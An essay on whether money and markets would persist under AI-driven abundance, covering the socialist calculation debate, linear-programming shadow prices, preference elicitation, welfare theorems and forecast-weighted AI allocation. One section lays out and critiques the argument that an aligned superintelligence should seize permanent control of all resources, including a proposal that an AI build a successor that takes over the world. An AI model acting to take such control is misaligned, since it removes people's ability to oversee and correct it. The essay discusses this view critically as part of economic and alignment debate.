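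Trammell also noted that some people's wants may never run out. Someone who hopes to explore the universe or enlarge her mind indefinitely has a reason to keep saving after others have stopped. In the long run she would own most of the wealth, and her demand for energy and computing power could keep both scarce for everybody else. This seems a stronger argument than the bounded-wants one, because it requires only a few people with very large ambitions rather than slight dissatisfaction in everyone.

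Goldstein and Salib's second reason is that population may grow along with output. If both grow a thousandfold, the average person is no richer.

Biological humans are very unlikely to multiply fast enough to use up material abundance on Musk's timescale. A population growing by 3% a year, which is very fast, takes about 234 years to grow a thousandfold, while robots that double every year take ten. People have also tended to have fewer children as their countries got richer. Digital minds could multiply much faster, because software can copy itself in minutes. If they had wants of their own and legal claims to resources, they could multiply until each had little more than it needed to run. The kinds that copied themselves most readily would also come to outnumber the rest.

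A law or a sufficiently powerful AI could limit copying, or a society could decide that copies have no claim on anyone else's resources. The population argument therefore applies to a future with many digital minds and no effective limits on their numbers. It gives much less reason to think that ten billion humans served by robots would run short of food or furniture.

### Rationing without money or private owners

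Abundance seems unlikely to satisfy every want, so some things, such as beach plots, will still be scarce. As Andersson says, "someone has to decide who gets to use them", but money is only one way to decide. Hibbard concludes too quickly that money will survive because scarcity will. One of his three examples is political influence, which democracies already distribute partly without money by giving each adult one vote and forbidding its sale, although money still buys influence in other ways.

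Societies ration many things without selling them. Hospitals allocate donated kidneys by medical need, compatibility and time spent waiting, and nearly every country bans their sale. Park authorities hold lotteries for permits to raft popular rivers. A town could give every family one week a year in the best beach house. These methods can be fairer than an auction when incomes are very unequal, since the highest bidder may simply be the richest.

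They can also be wasteful, because a family that hates the sea would get the same week as one that dreams about it all year. The two families could swap if the first wanted something the second had, such as a mountain cabin. With thousands of families and houses, finding matching swaps becomes difficult, and some kind of token makes it much easier.

Such a token would not have to be money in the ordinary sense. Some business schools give every student the same number of points to bid for places on popular courses, so students can bid more for the courses they care about most. But they can't earn interest on the points, inherit them or use them to buy the school. A rich society could ration beach houses this way while giving away food and clothes.

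Prices can also exist without private ownership, as market socialists propose. Hong Kong's government owns nearly all the territory's land and sells leases, so land has a market price even though almost none of it is privately owned. If a state owned the robots, mines and building land, it could charge for scarce things and share the revenue equally, and the economy would still use money without being capitalist.

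The Uncharted Territories essay *AI: How Do We Avoid Societal Collapse and Build a Utopia?* gives a more practical reason to keep money. An AI with a trillion tons of iron and a few million tons of rarer minerals would still have to divide them between computers, power stations and new land. If it served humans, it would need to know what mattered most to them, and the essay argues that people would show this by how they spend money. The AI would need that information, but giving everyone an equal number of points to spend could provide some of it without private ownership of the mines. A superintelligence that could learn what people want in other ways might ration resources by a plan, without payments.

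## Could a superintelligence replace market prices with a plan?

In the socialist calculation debate, which began in 1920, economists argued over whether a government that owned every mine and factory could use them sensibly without market prices. A superintelligence would be free of some of that government's limitations, so whether the case against planning still applies depends on which limitations it relied on.

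### Mises and the railway

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened the debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), which gives the example of a new railway. The railway would make goods cheaper to transport, but building it would use iron, coal, machines and labour. In a market economy, the builders can add up these costs in money and compare them with the savings. If the state owned all the iron and coal, nobody would trade them and they would have no prices. The planners could not subtract tonnes of iron from hours of labour, so in Mises's view they would have to rely on "vague estimates".

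Mises did not expect all trade to end under socialism. People who received a ration of cigars could swap them for cigarettes, and might use money to do it. If one cigar traded for five cigarettes, planners would learn something about what smokers wanted and could adjust production. But they would have no such guide to the value of the goods used to make other things, which Mises called goods of a higher order. A farmer can judge whether more pasture or more hunting would feed his household better, but Mises wrote that "the mind of one man alone" is too weak to make such judgments in an economy with countless intermediate products.

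A superintelligence would not have that weakness. Mises also conceded that planners might estimate an input's value by working out how much worse they could meet people's needs without it. He denied only that they could express the result in a common unit, as a market does with money. He accepted that an economy that never changed could manage without such calculations, though he thought no real economy was like that.

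### Lange's trial and error

In 1908 the Italian economist Enrico Barone described the best plan for a socialist economy with a set of equations like those for a competitive market. Oskar Lange, a Polish economist and socialist, argued in 1936 and 1937 that planners could solve such equations by trial and error. A planning board would announce a price for every input. Managers would treat the prices as fixed, choose the cheapest way to produce, and expand output until the cost of one more unit equalled its price. If factories ordered 120,000 tonnes of steel and the mills supplied only 90,000, the board would raise the price of steel. If steel piled up, the board would cut the price.

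Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian economist, objected that the board would need a great many inspectors to check whether managers had chosen the cheapest methods, as Jacek Kochanowicz recounts in his introduction to Mises's essay. Hayek also asked what would motivate the managers to choose them.

In a 1967 essay on the computer and the market, Lange wrote that he could now answer his critics much more simply. "So what's the trouble?" he asked, since a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He called the market "a computing device of the preelectronic age" that was slow, tended to overshoot, and made some people richer and others poorer each time it adjusted a price. But he accepted that some problems were too large for any computer of the time, and that socialist countries already used markets to distribute consumer goods.

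He thought market prices were a particularly poor guide to long-term investment, because they reflect current conditions, which a big investment will change. Nobody wanted a television set, for example, until there was a television industry. Planners would need to calculate what inputs would be worth in the future economy they were building.

Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, describe two rival histories of the debate. In the older one Lange won, while in the newer one he and the Austrians were addressing different problems. Lange had shown how to find the right prices for a fixed set of wants and techniques, but the Austrians were asking how an economy keeps up with changes in both. On this view, faster computers are irrelevant because the hard part is writing down the equations. Cottrell and Cockshott reject both histories. They agree that Lange's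 model was inadequate but think that better computing makes planning possible.

They propose to plan in hours of labour. Mises objected that labour hours don't fully account for the scarcity of raw materials. If two products each take ten hours, including the work of extracting their raw material, their labour cost is the same even if one uses twice as much of the same scarce material. Mises also doubted that planners could convert an hour of skilled work into hours of simple work without a market wage.

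Consumers would still influence production in Cottrell and Cockshott's scheme. Shops would set prices to match demand to supply, and if a lamp that took two hours to make sold for three hours' worth of labour tokens, the planners would increase lamp production. They also doubt that good planning always requires a common unit. For example, a butterfly's nervous system balances the energy used in flying against the chance of finding nectar without doing arithmetic.

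### How a plan can produce prices

Linear programming is a more general way to value inputs without trade. It finds the best plan when costs and benefits rise in proportion to output. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed an early form of it in 1939.

Suppose a workshop makes x tables and y bicycles. A table contributes 3 to the plan's goal and a bicycle contributes 5. Each table takes one hour on machine A and three hours of labour. Each bicycle takes two hours on machine B and two hours of labour. The workshop has 4 hours of machine A, 12 hours of machine B and 18 hours of labour. The planner has to

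maximise 3x + 5y, subject to x ≤ 4, 2y ≤ 12 and 3x + 2y ≤ 18.

Bicycles contribute more per hour of labour, so the planner makes six, the most that machine B allows. They take 12 hours of labour, which leaves 6 hours for two tables. The best plan is therefore x = 2 and y = 6, with a value of 36.

An input's shadow price is how much one more unit of it would raise the plan's value. An extra hour of labour would make a third of a table, so its shadow price is 1. An extra hour of machine B would make half a bicycle, worth 2.5, but would take an hour of labour away from tables, so its shadow price is 1.5. Machine A is idle for two of its four hours, so its shadow price is 0.

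These prices do what Mises thought only money could do. If someone suggests making a lamp that is worth 2 and takes an hour of machine B and an hour of labour, the planner can reject it at once, because those inputs are worth 2.5 elsewhere. The prices also reflect the shortage of machine B, which a count of labour hours would leave out. A table takes 3 hours of labour and a bicycle takes 2, but at shadow prices the table's inputs are worth 3 and the bicycle's are worth 5.

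Mises conceded that a planner might find an input's value by imagining its withdrawal, and shadow prices are very close to those values. He was wrong that the values could have no common unit, because the plan's goal provides one. But before calculating them, the planner had to know the stocks of inputs, the recipes, and how much people value a table and a bicycle. The accompanying table shows what happens when one of those facts changes.

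| Facts in the plan | Tables | Bicycles | Value of plan | Shadow price of machine A | Shadow price of machine B | Shadow price of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2 | 6 | 36 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| A table is worth 10 | 4 | 3 | 55 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| A bicycle needs one hour of machine B | 0 | 9 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

If people value a table at 10 and the planner thinks they value it at 3, the original plan gives them 50 instead of 55. The effect on investment could be worse, because the planner would build more of machine B, which is not scarce, and none of machine A, which is. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, a proposal for automating such plans, takes the targets as given and does not address how planners set them.

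### How hard is the computing?

The statistician Cosma Shalizi estimated how hard it would be to plan a whole economy in a 2012 essay, *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*. The Soviet economy had about 12 million kinds of product. With the methods he considered, computing time rises roughly with the 3.5th power of the plan's size, so a plan twice as large takes about 11 times as long. If a computer could solve a plan with 12 million variables in one second, a plan a thousand times larger would take about a thousand years. A real plan could easily be that much larger, because it would have to count the same good at different places and times as separate products, such as bread in Leeds on Monday and bread in Cornwall on Friday.

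Planners could do better than this by using the structure of the economy. Most possible links between products are absent, so a program can skip them. A bakery, for example, needs flour and ovens but not ship propellers. Computers have also become much faster since 2012.

In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), the researcher Sophie Huiberts reported that AI had solved what she calls the two big open problems in optimisation. The solutions, which OpenAI released on 24 November 2026, include a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. The limit on the number of arithmetic steps it needs depends only on the number of variables and constraints, and grows no faster than a fixed power of that number. For earlier methods with a comparable guarantee, the limit also depended on how many digits the data had. This is a great advance in theory, but a fixed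 power of 12 billion can still be an enormous number of steps.

Linear programming also leaves out much of what makes planning difficult, because it assumes that costs and benefits rise in proportion to output. Often they don't, since half a bridge is useless and a car factory may be efficient only if it is very large. When they don't, finding the best plan is usually much harder. But markets don't find the best plan either, and a superintelligence would only need to find a better one than the market does.

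Faster computation alone would therefore not solve the problem. A planner with an infinitely fast computer could still produce 50 instead of 55 in the workshop if it had the wrong value for tables.

### A simulated contest between a planner and a market

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a planner with two markets in artificial economies of 150 sectors. The planner estimated consumer demand with an error of about 3%, then calculated how much each sector had to produce, including the coal needed to make steel and the steel needed to make machines. One was an ordinary market, in which 140 firms produced more when they expected a higher margin and prices adjusted to shortages over ten rounds. The other market had smoother price changes and a larger emergency supply.

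A scoring program combined 11 kinds of loss, such as unmet essential needs, inequality and corruption, into a score where lower was better. Over the first ten economies, the planner averaged 0.102, the ordinary market 0.307 and the improved market 0.268. The planner also won in five further economies and in another hundred. A search found no cyberattacks, corruption or other disruptions that would make the planner lose to the improved market, but it took only 18 steps in each of five types of economy.

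These results depend heavily on how the program set up the markets. It assigned firms to sectors at random, so in a typical economy 61 of the 150 sectors had no firm, and no firm could enter them to meet demand, whereas the planner supplied every sector. The planner also had the complete table of production recipes and a special rule for essential goods, and the code fixed its violations of people's rights at zero. Despite the paper's title, the planner was entirely centralised. Fernández Salguero points out all these limits and concludes that the benchmark does not show that planning is better.

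The paper is more informative about computing. Calculating output for an artificial economy of 2,600 sectors took less than a hundredth of a second. But that calculation started with perfect knowledge of the production recipes, and the contest gave the planner nearly all the local knowledge that a real planner would have to collect.

### What went wrong in Soviet planning

Soviet planners had to collect that knowledge from people who often had reasons to hide it. Yuri Maltsev, who had worked at the Soviet Academy of Sciences, wrote in his 1990 foreword to Mises's essay that officials had to set 22 million prices, 460,000 wage rates and more than 90 million work quotas. He quoted the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko's joke that a fully balanced and checked plan for the next year would take 30,000 years to prepare, even with computers. He also cited official statistics showing that 234 of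 277 basic consumer goods were missing from the state distribution system. Maltsev was a fierce opponent of socialism writing as the system collapsed, so his account is one-sided, but shortages were certainly persistent.

Some of the trouble came from incentives. Maltsev explains that planners set an enterprise's profit as a percentage of its costs. At a rate of 10%, a factory earned 5 roubles on a coat that cost 50 to make, and 8 if it let the cost rise to 80. Planners also tended to base next year's target on this year's output, so a manager who had a target of 100 tractors and could make 120 was better off making 102 and keeping quiet about the spare capacity.

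A superintelligence could avoid many of these problems. It could keep millions of targets consistent and notice that a coat factory was using far too much cloth. If copies of it ran the factories and shared its aims, they would have no reason to hide spare capacity. If several systems with different aims ran them, that incentive would return. Even with copies of itself running every factory, the superintelligence would still have to find out what people wanted.

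### Knowledge in many heads

Hayek put knowledge at the centre of the debate in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He wrote that the facts needed to plan an economy are "never for the whole society 'given' to a single mind". Gogoll (2026) summarises the reasons in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*. The knowledge is scattered among many people, much of it concerns a particular time and place, and it may be out of date before it reaches a central planner. Some of it is tacit, meaning people cannot readily put it into words. For example, a baker may know by touch when dough is ready but be unable to write a rule for it.

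Prices let people respond to events they have not heard about. When frost in Brazil pushes up the price of coffee, a café owner in Leeds buys less of it without knowing about the frost. Hayek thought no central office could gather all the relevant facts and respond in time.

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens this argument by turning tacit knowledge into data. An AI system can learn a skilled worker's methods from recordings of the work, even if the worker cannot explain them. It can then copy this knowledge to the centre at almost no cost.

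Their model has a headquarters and several local managers, such as the managers of cafés in a chain. If only the manager can know the neighbourhood's tastes, it is better for her to own the café, because she then has more reason to learn them. If AI lets headquarters have that knowledge too, the advantages of coordination may matter more. With N cafés, of which headquarters can keep track of K, central ownership is certainly better when

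λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Here λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α is the share of that value (before the multiplication) that she could obtain without headquarters. Suppose there are ten cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can keep track of only two cafés, λ has to exceed about 6.2. If AI lets it keep track of all ten, a λ of 1.24 is enough.

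Some firms centralised decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell shops when to mix dough and when to give away samples. By 1991 Walmart had a system that reordered goods for each store automatically. But both firms bought their flour, lorries and buildings at market prices. Mises had argued in 1920 that state-owned firms, too, could calculate because they had a market around them. The success of large firms shows that planning can work on a large scale, but not that it can work without outside prices.

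Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI could also move knowledge from head offices to local owners. An independent restaurant owner with a good AI system, for example, might no longer need a chain's head office for its tacit knowledge about marketing and supplies. He also doubts that a model of firms can support sweeping conclusions about Hayek and socialism. The first objection is strong if many people have powerful AI, but weaker against a singleton, which would have no rivals.

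### Watching, asking and simulating

Goldstein and Salib distinguish between aggregating information and eliciting it. Computers have made it much easier to combine and analyse data that somebody already has. It is less clear how an AI would get people to reveal information they cannot put into words. Markets do this by offering people many products at different prices and letting them choose.

A superintelligence could start to learn what people want from records of what billions of them had bought, and from watching which chairs they sat in and which meals they left unfinished. But purchases are informative partly because the buyer gives something up. If a woman takes a free umbrella and a free bicycle, the planner learns that she has some use for both, but not which she would keep if there were too few to go round. To learn that, the planner would have to let her choose between them, perhaps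 with a limited number of points to spend.

Asking people is easy but less reliable, since they often say they would pay more for something than they actually do. There are also too many possible questions. Just 20 goods that a person can either have or not have make more than a million combinations. The planner would have to ask a few well-chosen questions and infer the rest from what it knew about that person and others like her. A superintelligence might do this very well for bread and shoes. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect it to be harder for unusual tastes, because there is less data to learn from.

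The planner might instead simulate how a person would choose, and test the simulation by comparing its predictions with what she later did. Small errors, such as choosing her second-favourite soup, would not matter much. Larger choices, such as whether to move to another country, may depend on things she has told nobody or has not yet thought about. A simulation detailed enough to capture those might itself have experiences that matter morally, which would be a reason not to run it for every household every day.

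The elicitation argument is a good reason to let people choose between scarce things, but a weaker reason for private ownership of factories. Mises allowed for trade in consumer goods under socialism, and a planner could learn from that trade while owning everything used in production. Goldstein and Salib might answer that founders and investors have tacit knowledge too. A woman with a hunch that her town wants a silent café can open one without first convincing a planner. That is an advantage if her hunch is based on something the planner does not know, which will happen less often the better the planner understands the town.

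### Reasons to lie

People may also know what they want but misreport it. If a planner gives more heating fuel to people who say they feel the cold, everyone has a reason to say so. Watching how people behave only partly solves this, because someone who knows they are being watched can leave the windows open to appear to need more fuel.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz showed in 1972 that markets have this problem too. With a limited number of traders, no system of voluntary exchange can both guarantee an efficient result and make honesty everyone's best policy. For example, a large buyer of wheat can keep the price down by pretending to want less. The gain from such tricks usually shrinks as the number of traders grows.

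Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a related result in 1983 for one buyer and one seller. Suppose Anna owns a boat, and she and Ben each value it at somewhere between £0 and £100. Each knows only their own value, and every value is equally likely. They ought to trade whenever Ben values the boat more. But Anna has a reason to overstate her value and Ben to understate his, so some good trades fail. Without an outside subsidy, the best voluntary scheme has them trade only when Ben's value is at least £25 higher than Anna's, and it achieves about 84% of the possible gain.

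A planner could do better by paying for honesty. It could charge Ben whatever value Anna reports and pay Anna whatever value Ben reports. If Anna says £40 and Ben says £70, he pays £40, she receives £70, and the planner loses £30. Neither can gain by lying, because each person's report affects whether they trade but not how much that person pays or receives. The planner could recover its losses through a compulsory tax that did not depend on the reports, an option not available in voluntary bargaining. But the scheme works only if people care about the payments, so the planner would have to keep something very like money.

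Without payments, a superintelligence could punish people whose claims differed from its own estimates. Fernández Salguero tested such a rule on 1,500 simulated needs, with reports that overstated them by 15% to 140%. An audit caught about 91% of the exaggerations, and on average the penalties left people who lied worse off. But the audit used a fairly accurate and incorruptible estimate of each person's true need, which a real planner would have to find out. The test also did not look for the most profitable lie. A superintelligence might be able to read people's wants from their faces or brains, which would make lying difficult, but people might reasonably object to living under such a planner.

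### Choices and inventions that lie ahead

In 1968 Hayek went further and described competition as a way of discovering facts that nobody would otherwise know. Goldstein and Salib build on this to make a stronger version of the elicitation argument, in which some information may not exist until a person sees real options and prices and makes a choice. For example, a man may have no preference about sailing until he goes on holiday by the sea, so nobody could discover it beforehand.

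If that is right, a perfect record of everything in his head today would not contain the answer, but it might contain enough to predict how he would respond. People often predict choices their friends have not yet made, and a superintelligence would presumably be better at it. Hayek's point is stronger when a choice depends on a long chain of experiences, because the planner would have to predict the experiences too. The planner could instead let people try things and change the plan afterwards, though this would waste some resources. Markets also waste a good deal in this way, for example when a restaurant fails.

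Inventions raise a similar problem for production. In the workshop, machine B had a shadow price of 1.5, so a planner might sensibly have built more of these machines. If someone then finds a way to make a bicycle with one hour of machine B instead of two, machine B's shadow price falls to 0 and the new machines are useless. The planner could have avoided the mistake only by predicting the invention. The philosopher Karl Popper pointed out that nobody can fully predict their own future discoveries, because they would then have made them already.

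This limit would also apply to a superintelligence. But if it did nearly all the research itself, it would know which problems it was working on and how close it seemed to a solution. No minister or investor knows this about the whole economy. It could delay building machines that were likely to become obsolete, and fund several approaches when it was unsure which would work. It would still need reserves for surprises, and its shadow prices for the distant future would be only as accurate as its forecasts.

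*A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues, 2026) begins to translate Mises's ideas into mathematical logic. It describes people who rank their goals and use scarce means to achieve them, in terms of six basic relations such as "this person prefers this goal to that one at this time". A computer has verified that a simple model, with Robinson Crusoe alone on his island, satisfies all the system's axioms, so they do not contradict each other. The paper proves several of Mises's claims from these axioms, for instance that choosing one action means giving up the goal of another. Proving that each extra unit of a good serves a less urgent goal required five more assumptions, which Mises had left implicit in the word "rational".

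The paper sketches two results about planning but leaves their proofs to future work. One is that a language containing only each person's ranking of goals cannot express which allocation is best for society. If Anna and Ben both rank bread first and there is one loaf, their rankings don't determine who should get it. Adding prices makes it possible to state an answer, but a planner could also do this by adding its own judgement of how much each person's needs count, as the workshop planner did by assigning numbers to tables and bicycles.

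The other result is that no algorithm could decide, for every possible economy, whether a planner's target is achievable. The proof sketch matches every possible computer program with an economy. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether any given program will eventually stop, and the planning problem would be at least as hard. But programmers often prove that a particular program will stop, and a planner might similarly be able to plan the one economy it had. The limit would also apply to any computation that a market carries out.

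Komendarczyk and colleagues restrict their result to algorithms that run on physical devices. They exempt an omniscient planner, such as a god, that would know everyone's values and could foresee the future. A superintelligence would run on physical devices, so it would not be exempt, no matter how much better it was than a ministry at predicting what people wanted.

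## Would an aligned superintelligence allocate resources itself?

Even a superintelligence that was far from omniscient could plan an economy better than markets run it. Whether it would do so depends on its aims and on whether anyone could stop it. Some people who write about AI safety on internet forums think it will obviously make the economy obsolete, and are puzzled when others ask how it will affect the economy. Their critics reply that a machine that served many people well would end up working much like a market.

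### The case that it would

The argument for replacing the economy has four premises:

1. An economy has no aims, but a superintelligence is an agent, so it can notice that resources are badly distributed and change that.
2. The first superintelligence, or a fixed group of them that merge their aims, gains permanent control of all resources.
3. The superintelligence in control is aligned with humanity as a whole, and cares about property only as far as property is good for people.
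4. Trade is not its best way to learn what people want.

If all four are true, the superintelligence does not need markets. People might still trade for fun, but nobody would have to trade to meet their basic needs.

In an economy, a series of voluntary sales can leave one family with ten houses and another with none, and this is not a mistake under the rules of trade. An agent that cared about both families would compare the possible outcomes and give the second family a house.

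Tamsin Leake, who co-founded the AI alignment group Orthogonal, expects AI to either kill everyone or create a utopia in which earlier wealth probably won't matter. She would give people as much of the future as they would have controlled if nobody had gained power unfairly. Under this rule, a dictator would get some of what he values, but less than his army could have won him. The forum essay *on owning galaxies* likewise argues that an AI with humanity's interests at heart would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it took over.

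Permanent control matters because an agent with rivals may have to compete. If one AI spends half its resources on people's welfare and another spends everything on growth, the second may eventually push out the first. Leake argues that an aligned AI could escape this pressure by designing a successor that takes over the world and corrects its own errors almost perfectly until the end of the universe. Error correction can keep copies of a program identical for a very long time, but it would also preserve any small mistake in the original aims.

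Leake also argues that a harmful competitive process would probably either grow until it destroyed everything or be weak enough for aligned AIs and people to stamp out. But many problems persist without destroying society. Burglary, for example, persists because preventing the last few burglaries would take more policing than it was worth. A superintelligence might tolerate some competition for the same reason.

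If several superintelligences appeared at about the same time, supporters of the argument would expect a "value handshake", in which the systems jointly build a successor instead of fighting. The successor's goal would combine theirs in fixed proportions, and it would act as a single agent.

A superintelligence would have ways other than trade to learn what people want, and even giving them points to spend would not require private owners.

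Rich countries don't leave distribution to markets alone, which weakens the premise about aims. Goldstein and Salib defend markets governed by democracies, and voters can notice that one family has ten houses and another has none. The fair comparison is therefore between a superintelligence and an economy with a government, both of which can pursue aims. The superintelligence might well do better, since governments are slow and rich people lobby them, but its advantage would be greater competence and honesty.

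### A market inside the machine

The main reply comes from jacob_cannell, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, who does not see a superintelligence as "substantially different than an upload economy" (*All of jacob_cannell's Comments + Replies*). An upload is a human mind running as software. He expects uploading in any good future because people will want it, and he expects uploads to become more and more like AIs. The result would be a society of many agents with different values.

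A superintelligence that served everyone well would aim for a Pareto efficient outcome, where no change could make anybody better off without making somebody else worse off. jacob_cannell argues that any system that achieves this must be organised like a market, and that unequal wealth and power are an unavoidable side effect. On this view, even a lone superintelligence would have to weigh people's aims against each other and give more influence to those who made better predictions.

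The claim about weighing aims is close to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that each person chooses between uncertain prospects by maximising the average value of some measure of their own welfare, and that the planner also maximises the average value of some goal. Suppose too that everyone agrees on the probabilities, and that the planner is indifferent between two prospects whenever every person is. Then the planner's goal must be a weighted sum of people's welfare:

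goal = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ.

Here u₁ is the first person's welfare and w₁ is the weight the planner gives it.

For example, Ada and Bill live on an island with 100 apples and 100 units of oil. Ada cares more about apples and Bill cares more about oil:

Ada's welfare = ¾ ln(apples) + ¼ ln(oil)

Bill's welfare = ¼ ln(apples) + ¾ ln(oil)

The logarithms mean that an extra apple matters less to someone who already has many. If Ada has a apples, one more is worth 0.75/a to her and 0.25/(100 − a) to Bill. A planner that weighs them equally gives Ada apples until these two values are equal, which happens at 75. By the same reasoning, she gets 25 units of oil, and Bill gets the remaining 25 apples and 75 units of oil.

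Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. If the planner gave Ada a weight of ¾ and Bill ¼, she would get 90 apples and half the oil. The theorem also doesn't establish how to compare one person's welfare with another's. Multiplying Ada's welfare measure by ten would leave her own choices unchanged, but a planner that used the new measure with the old weights would give her far more. Whoever designs the planner has to make that comparison, which is a moral judgement.

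Adding up welfare can also produce results that many people would call bad. If Ada gained two points of welfare from every extra unit of any resource, however much she already had, and Bill gained one, maximizing their total welfare with equal weights would give Ada everything. Supporters of the replacement argument expect an aligned superintelligence to recognize that sharing would be better. It would then have to give Ada a smaller weight or measure her welfare differently, so it would need a view about fairness.

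The economist Peter Diamond raised another objection in 1967. Suppose there is one dose of a medicine that Ada and Bill need equally. If Harsanyi's planner gave their welfare equal weight, it would be indifferent between giving the dose to Ada and tossing a coin for it. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives Bill a chance. A superintelligence that agreed with them would not meet the conditions of Harsanyi's theorem, though it could still take everyone's welfare into account.

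### What an ideal market achieves

The first welfare theorem states that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. In a competitive equilibrium, people buy what they like best from what they can afford, firms maximise profit, and supply equals demand. The theorem assumes that nobody is large enough to influence prices, that people always want at least a little more of something, and that there is a market for everything people care about. The last assumption rules out externalities, such as smoke that harms a factory's neighbours without costing the factory anything.

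To prove this, suppose another possible allocation made Ada better off and nobody worse off. At the market's prices, her new bundle must cost more than she could afford, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as they spent, because otherwise they could have bought something better with the money left over. The new allocation would therefore cost more than everyone's budgets combined. That is impossible, because firms were already producing the most valuable output they could at those prices.

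The assumption that people always want more could fail in a world of abundance. If Bill had everything he wanted and owned 50 apples he would never eat, he would have no reason to sell them. Ada could benefit from the apples without leaving Bill worse off, so the market outcome would be inefficient unless Bill were generous.

Conversely, under the second welfare theorem, redistribution can turn any Pareto efficient allocation into a competitive equilibrium if preferences and production are convex and a continuity condition holds (Perrier, 2026, *Post-AGI Economies*). Convex preferences mean that people like a mixture of two equally good bundles at least as much as either one. Convex production excludes cases such as a car factory that is efficient only when it is very large. The redistribution must also be made through lump sums that people cannot change by working less or hiding what they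 own.

In principle, then, a society can choose a fair distribution first and let markets allocate resources from there. But to choose the right transfers, a government would need to know a good deal about what people want and can do, which is much of what a planner would need to know.

For example, suppose Ada and Bill each start with 50 apples and 50 units of oil, and both goods cost £1, so each has £100 to spend. With these preferences, Ada always spends three quarters of her money on apples, so she buys 75 apples and 25 units of oil, while Bill buys the reverse. Together they want 100 of each good, which is exactly the supply, so these prices clear the market. The result is the same as the equal-weights plan.

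The match also holds for unequal shares. A planner that gives Ada a weight of 75% produces the same allocation as a market in which she starts with 75% of each good. In the accompanying table, a welfare of 57 means the person is as well off as with 57 apples and 57 units of oil.

| Ada's weight in the plan, or starting share of both goods | Ada's apples | Ada's oil | Price of an apple in units of oil | Ada's welfare | Bill's welfare |
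|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75 | 25 | 1.00 | 57.0 | 57.0 |
| 75% | 90 | 50 | 1.67 | 77.7 | 33.4 |
| 90% | 96.4 | 75 | 2.33 | 90.6 | 15.4 |

The planner's shadow prices match the market prices too. When the planner gives Ada a weight of 75%, an extra apple adds 1.67 times as much to the planner's goal as an extra unit of oil.

### What the island shows about both sides

Goldstein and Salib infer from the theorems that central planning could not make a Pareto improvement on a market that has no market failures, at least in allocating existing resources. They are right about the island, because in every row of the table, even a planner with perfect knowledge could not help either Ada or Bill without hurting the other.

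But a planner might reasonably want to help Bill. If Ada starts with three quarters of everything, trade leaves her with a welfare of 77.7 and Bill with 33.4. A planner that cared about them equally would move both to 57, and the first theorem is no argument against this. A Pareto efficient world could have one person living in luxury and eight billion in misery. Goldstein and Salib accept that efficiency in terms of wealth differs from welfare, and favour taxes and transfers to correct the difference. On the island, a tax that moved 25 apples and 25 units of oil from Ada to Bill before they traded would also bring both to 57.

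Goldstein and Salib also argue that trade brings resources to the people who value them most, regardless of who had them first. That is partly true on the island. If Bill started with all the apples and Ada with all the oil, they would still trade until she had 75 apples and he had 75 units of oil. But if Ada started with 90% of both goods, she would end up with 75 units of oil, even though Bill cares three times as much about oil as she does. In a market, valuing something most means being willing to pay the most for it, which depends heavily on wealth.

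The same outcome is possible without private owners. The islanders could own the orchard and the oil well in common and give 100 tokens each to Ada and Bill, who would buy exactly what they bought in the private market. A planner that knew their tastes could instead deliver the same goods to them without tokens.

jacob_cannell is therefore right that an efficient planner's calculations can look like a market, with weights in place of wealth and shadow prices in place of prices. But this resemblance is not enough to save capitalism, since the calculations involve no owners, investors or profits. It also does not make inequality unavoidable, as the equal result in the first row of the table shows.

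Some efficient plans don't resemble a competitive market. Suppose a bridge is expensive to build but costs nothing to cross, and is never crowded. The efficient toll is zero, because any toll would keep away people who could have crossed at no cost to anyone. A private owner who charged nothing couldn't recover the cost of building it. A planner could build the bridge and let people cross for free. Governments often do this, so the example is stronger evidence against markets alone than against markets combined with a government.

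### Giving more influence to better predictors

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, but people often don't. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, extended the idea in 2017 to an AI that serves parties with different beliefs. For its policy to be Pareto efficient by each party's own beliefs, the AI has to change the weights as events unfold:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability that the party gave to what happened.

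(The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".)

Suppose an AI will divide 100 loaves of bread between Ada and Bill tomorrow, and each person's welfare is the logarithm of the loaves they get. The AI starts by weighting their welfare equally. Ada thinks there is an 80% chance of rain, and Bill thinks there is a 20% chance. If it rains, Ada's weight becomes four times Bill's, so she gets 80 loaves and he gets 20. If it stays dry, he gets 80 and she gets 20. Given their own beliefs, each finds this plan as good as a guaranteed 60.6 loaves, which is better than the 50 they would get from an equal split.

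Ada and Bill could have reached the same result by betting on the weather in a market, so this is the strongest part of jacob_cannell's reply. Inequality could also grow this way. If they made the same forecasts again and it rained both days, Ada's weight would be 16 times Bill's, and she would get about 94 of every 100 loaves.

But Ada and Bill cannot both be right. If the true chance of rain is 50%, the plan is only as good for each of them as a guaranteed 40 loaves, which is worse than the equal split. A superintelligence that knew the true chance could tell them. If they believed it, they would no longer disagree, and the AI would have no reason to change their weights. jacob_cannell says the AI must judge each action by people's own beliefs, but a machine that cared about their welfare might refuse to help them make a bad bet.

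Luck can also raise a forecaster's weight. If rain is as likely as not and Ada and Bill each repeat their own forecast every day, there is about a 34% chance that one of them will have at least 99.6% of the total weight after ten days, even though neither predicted the weather well.

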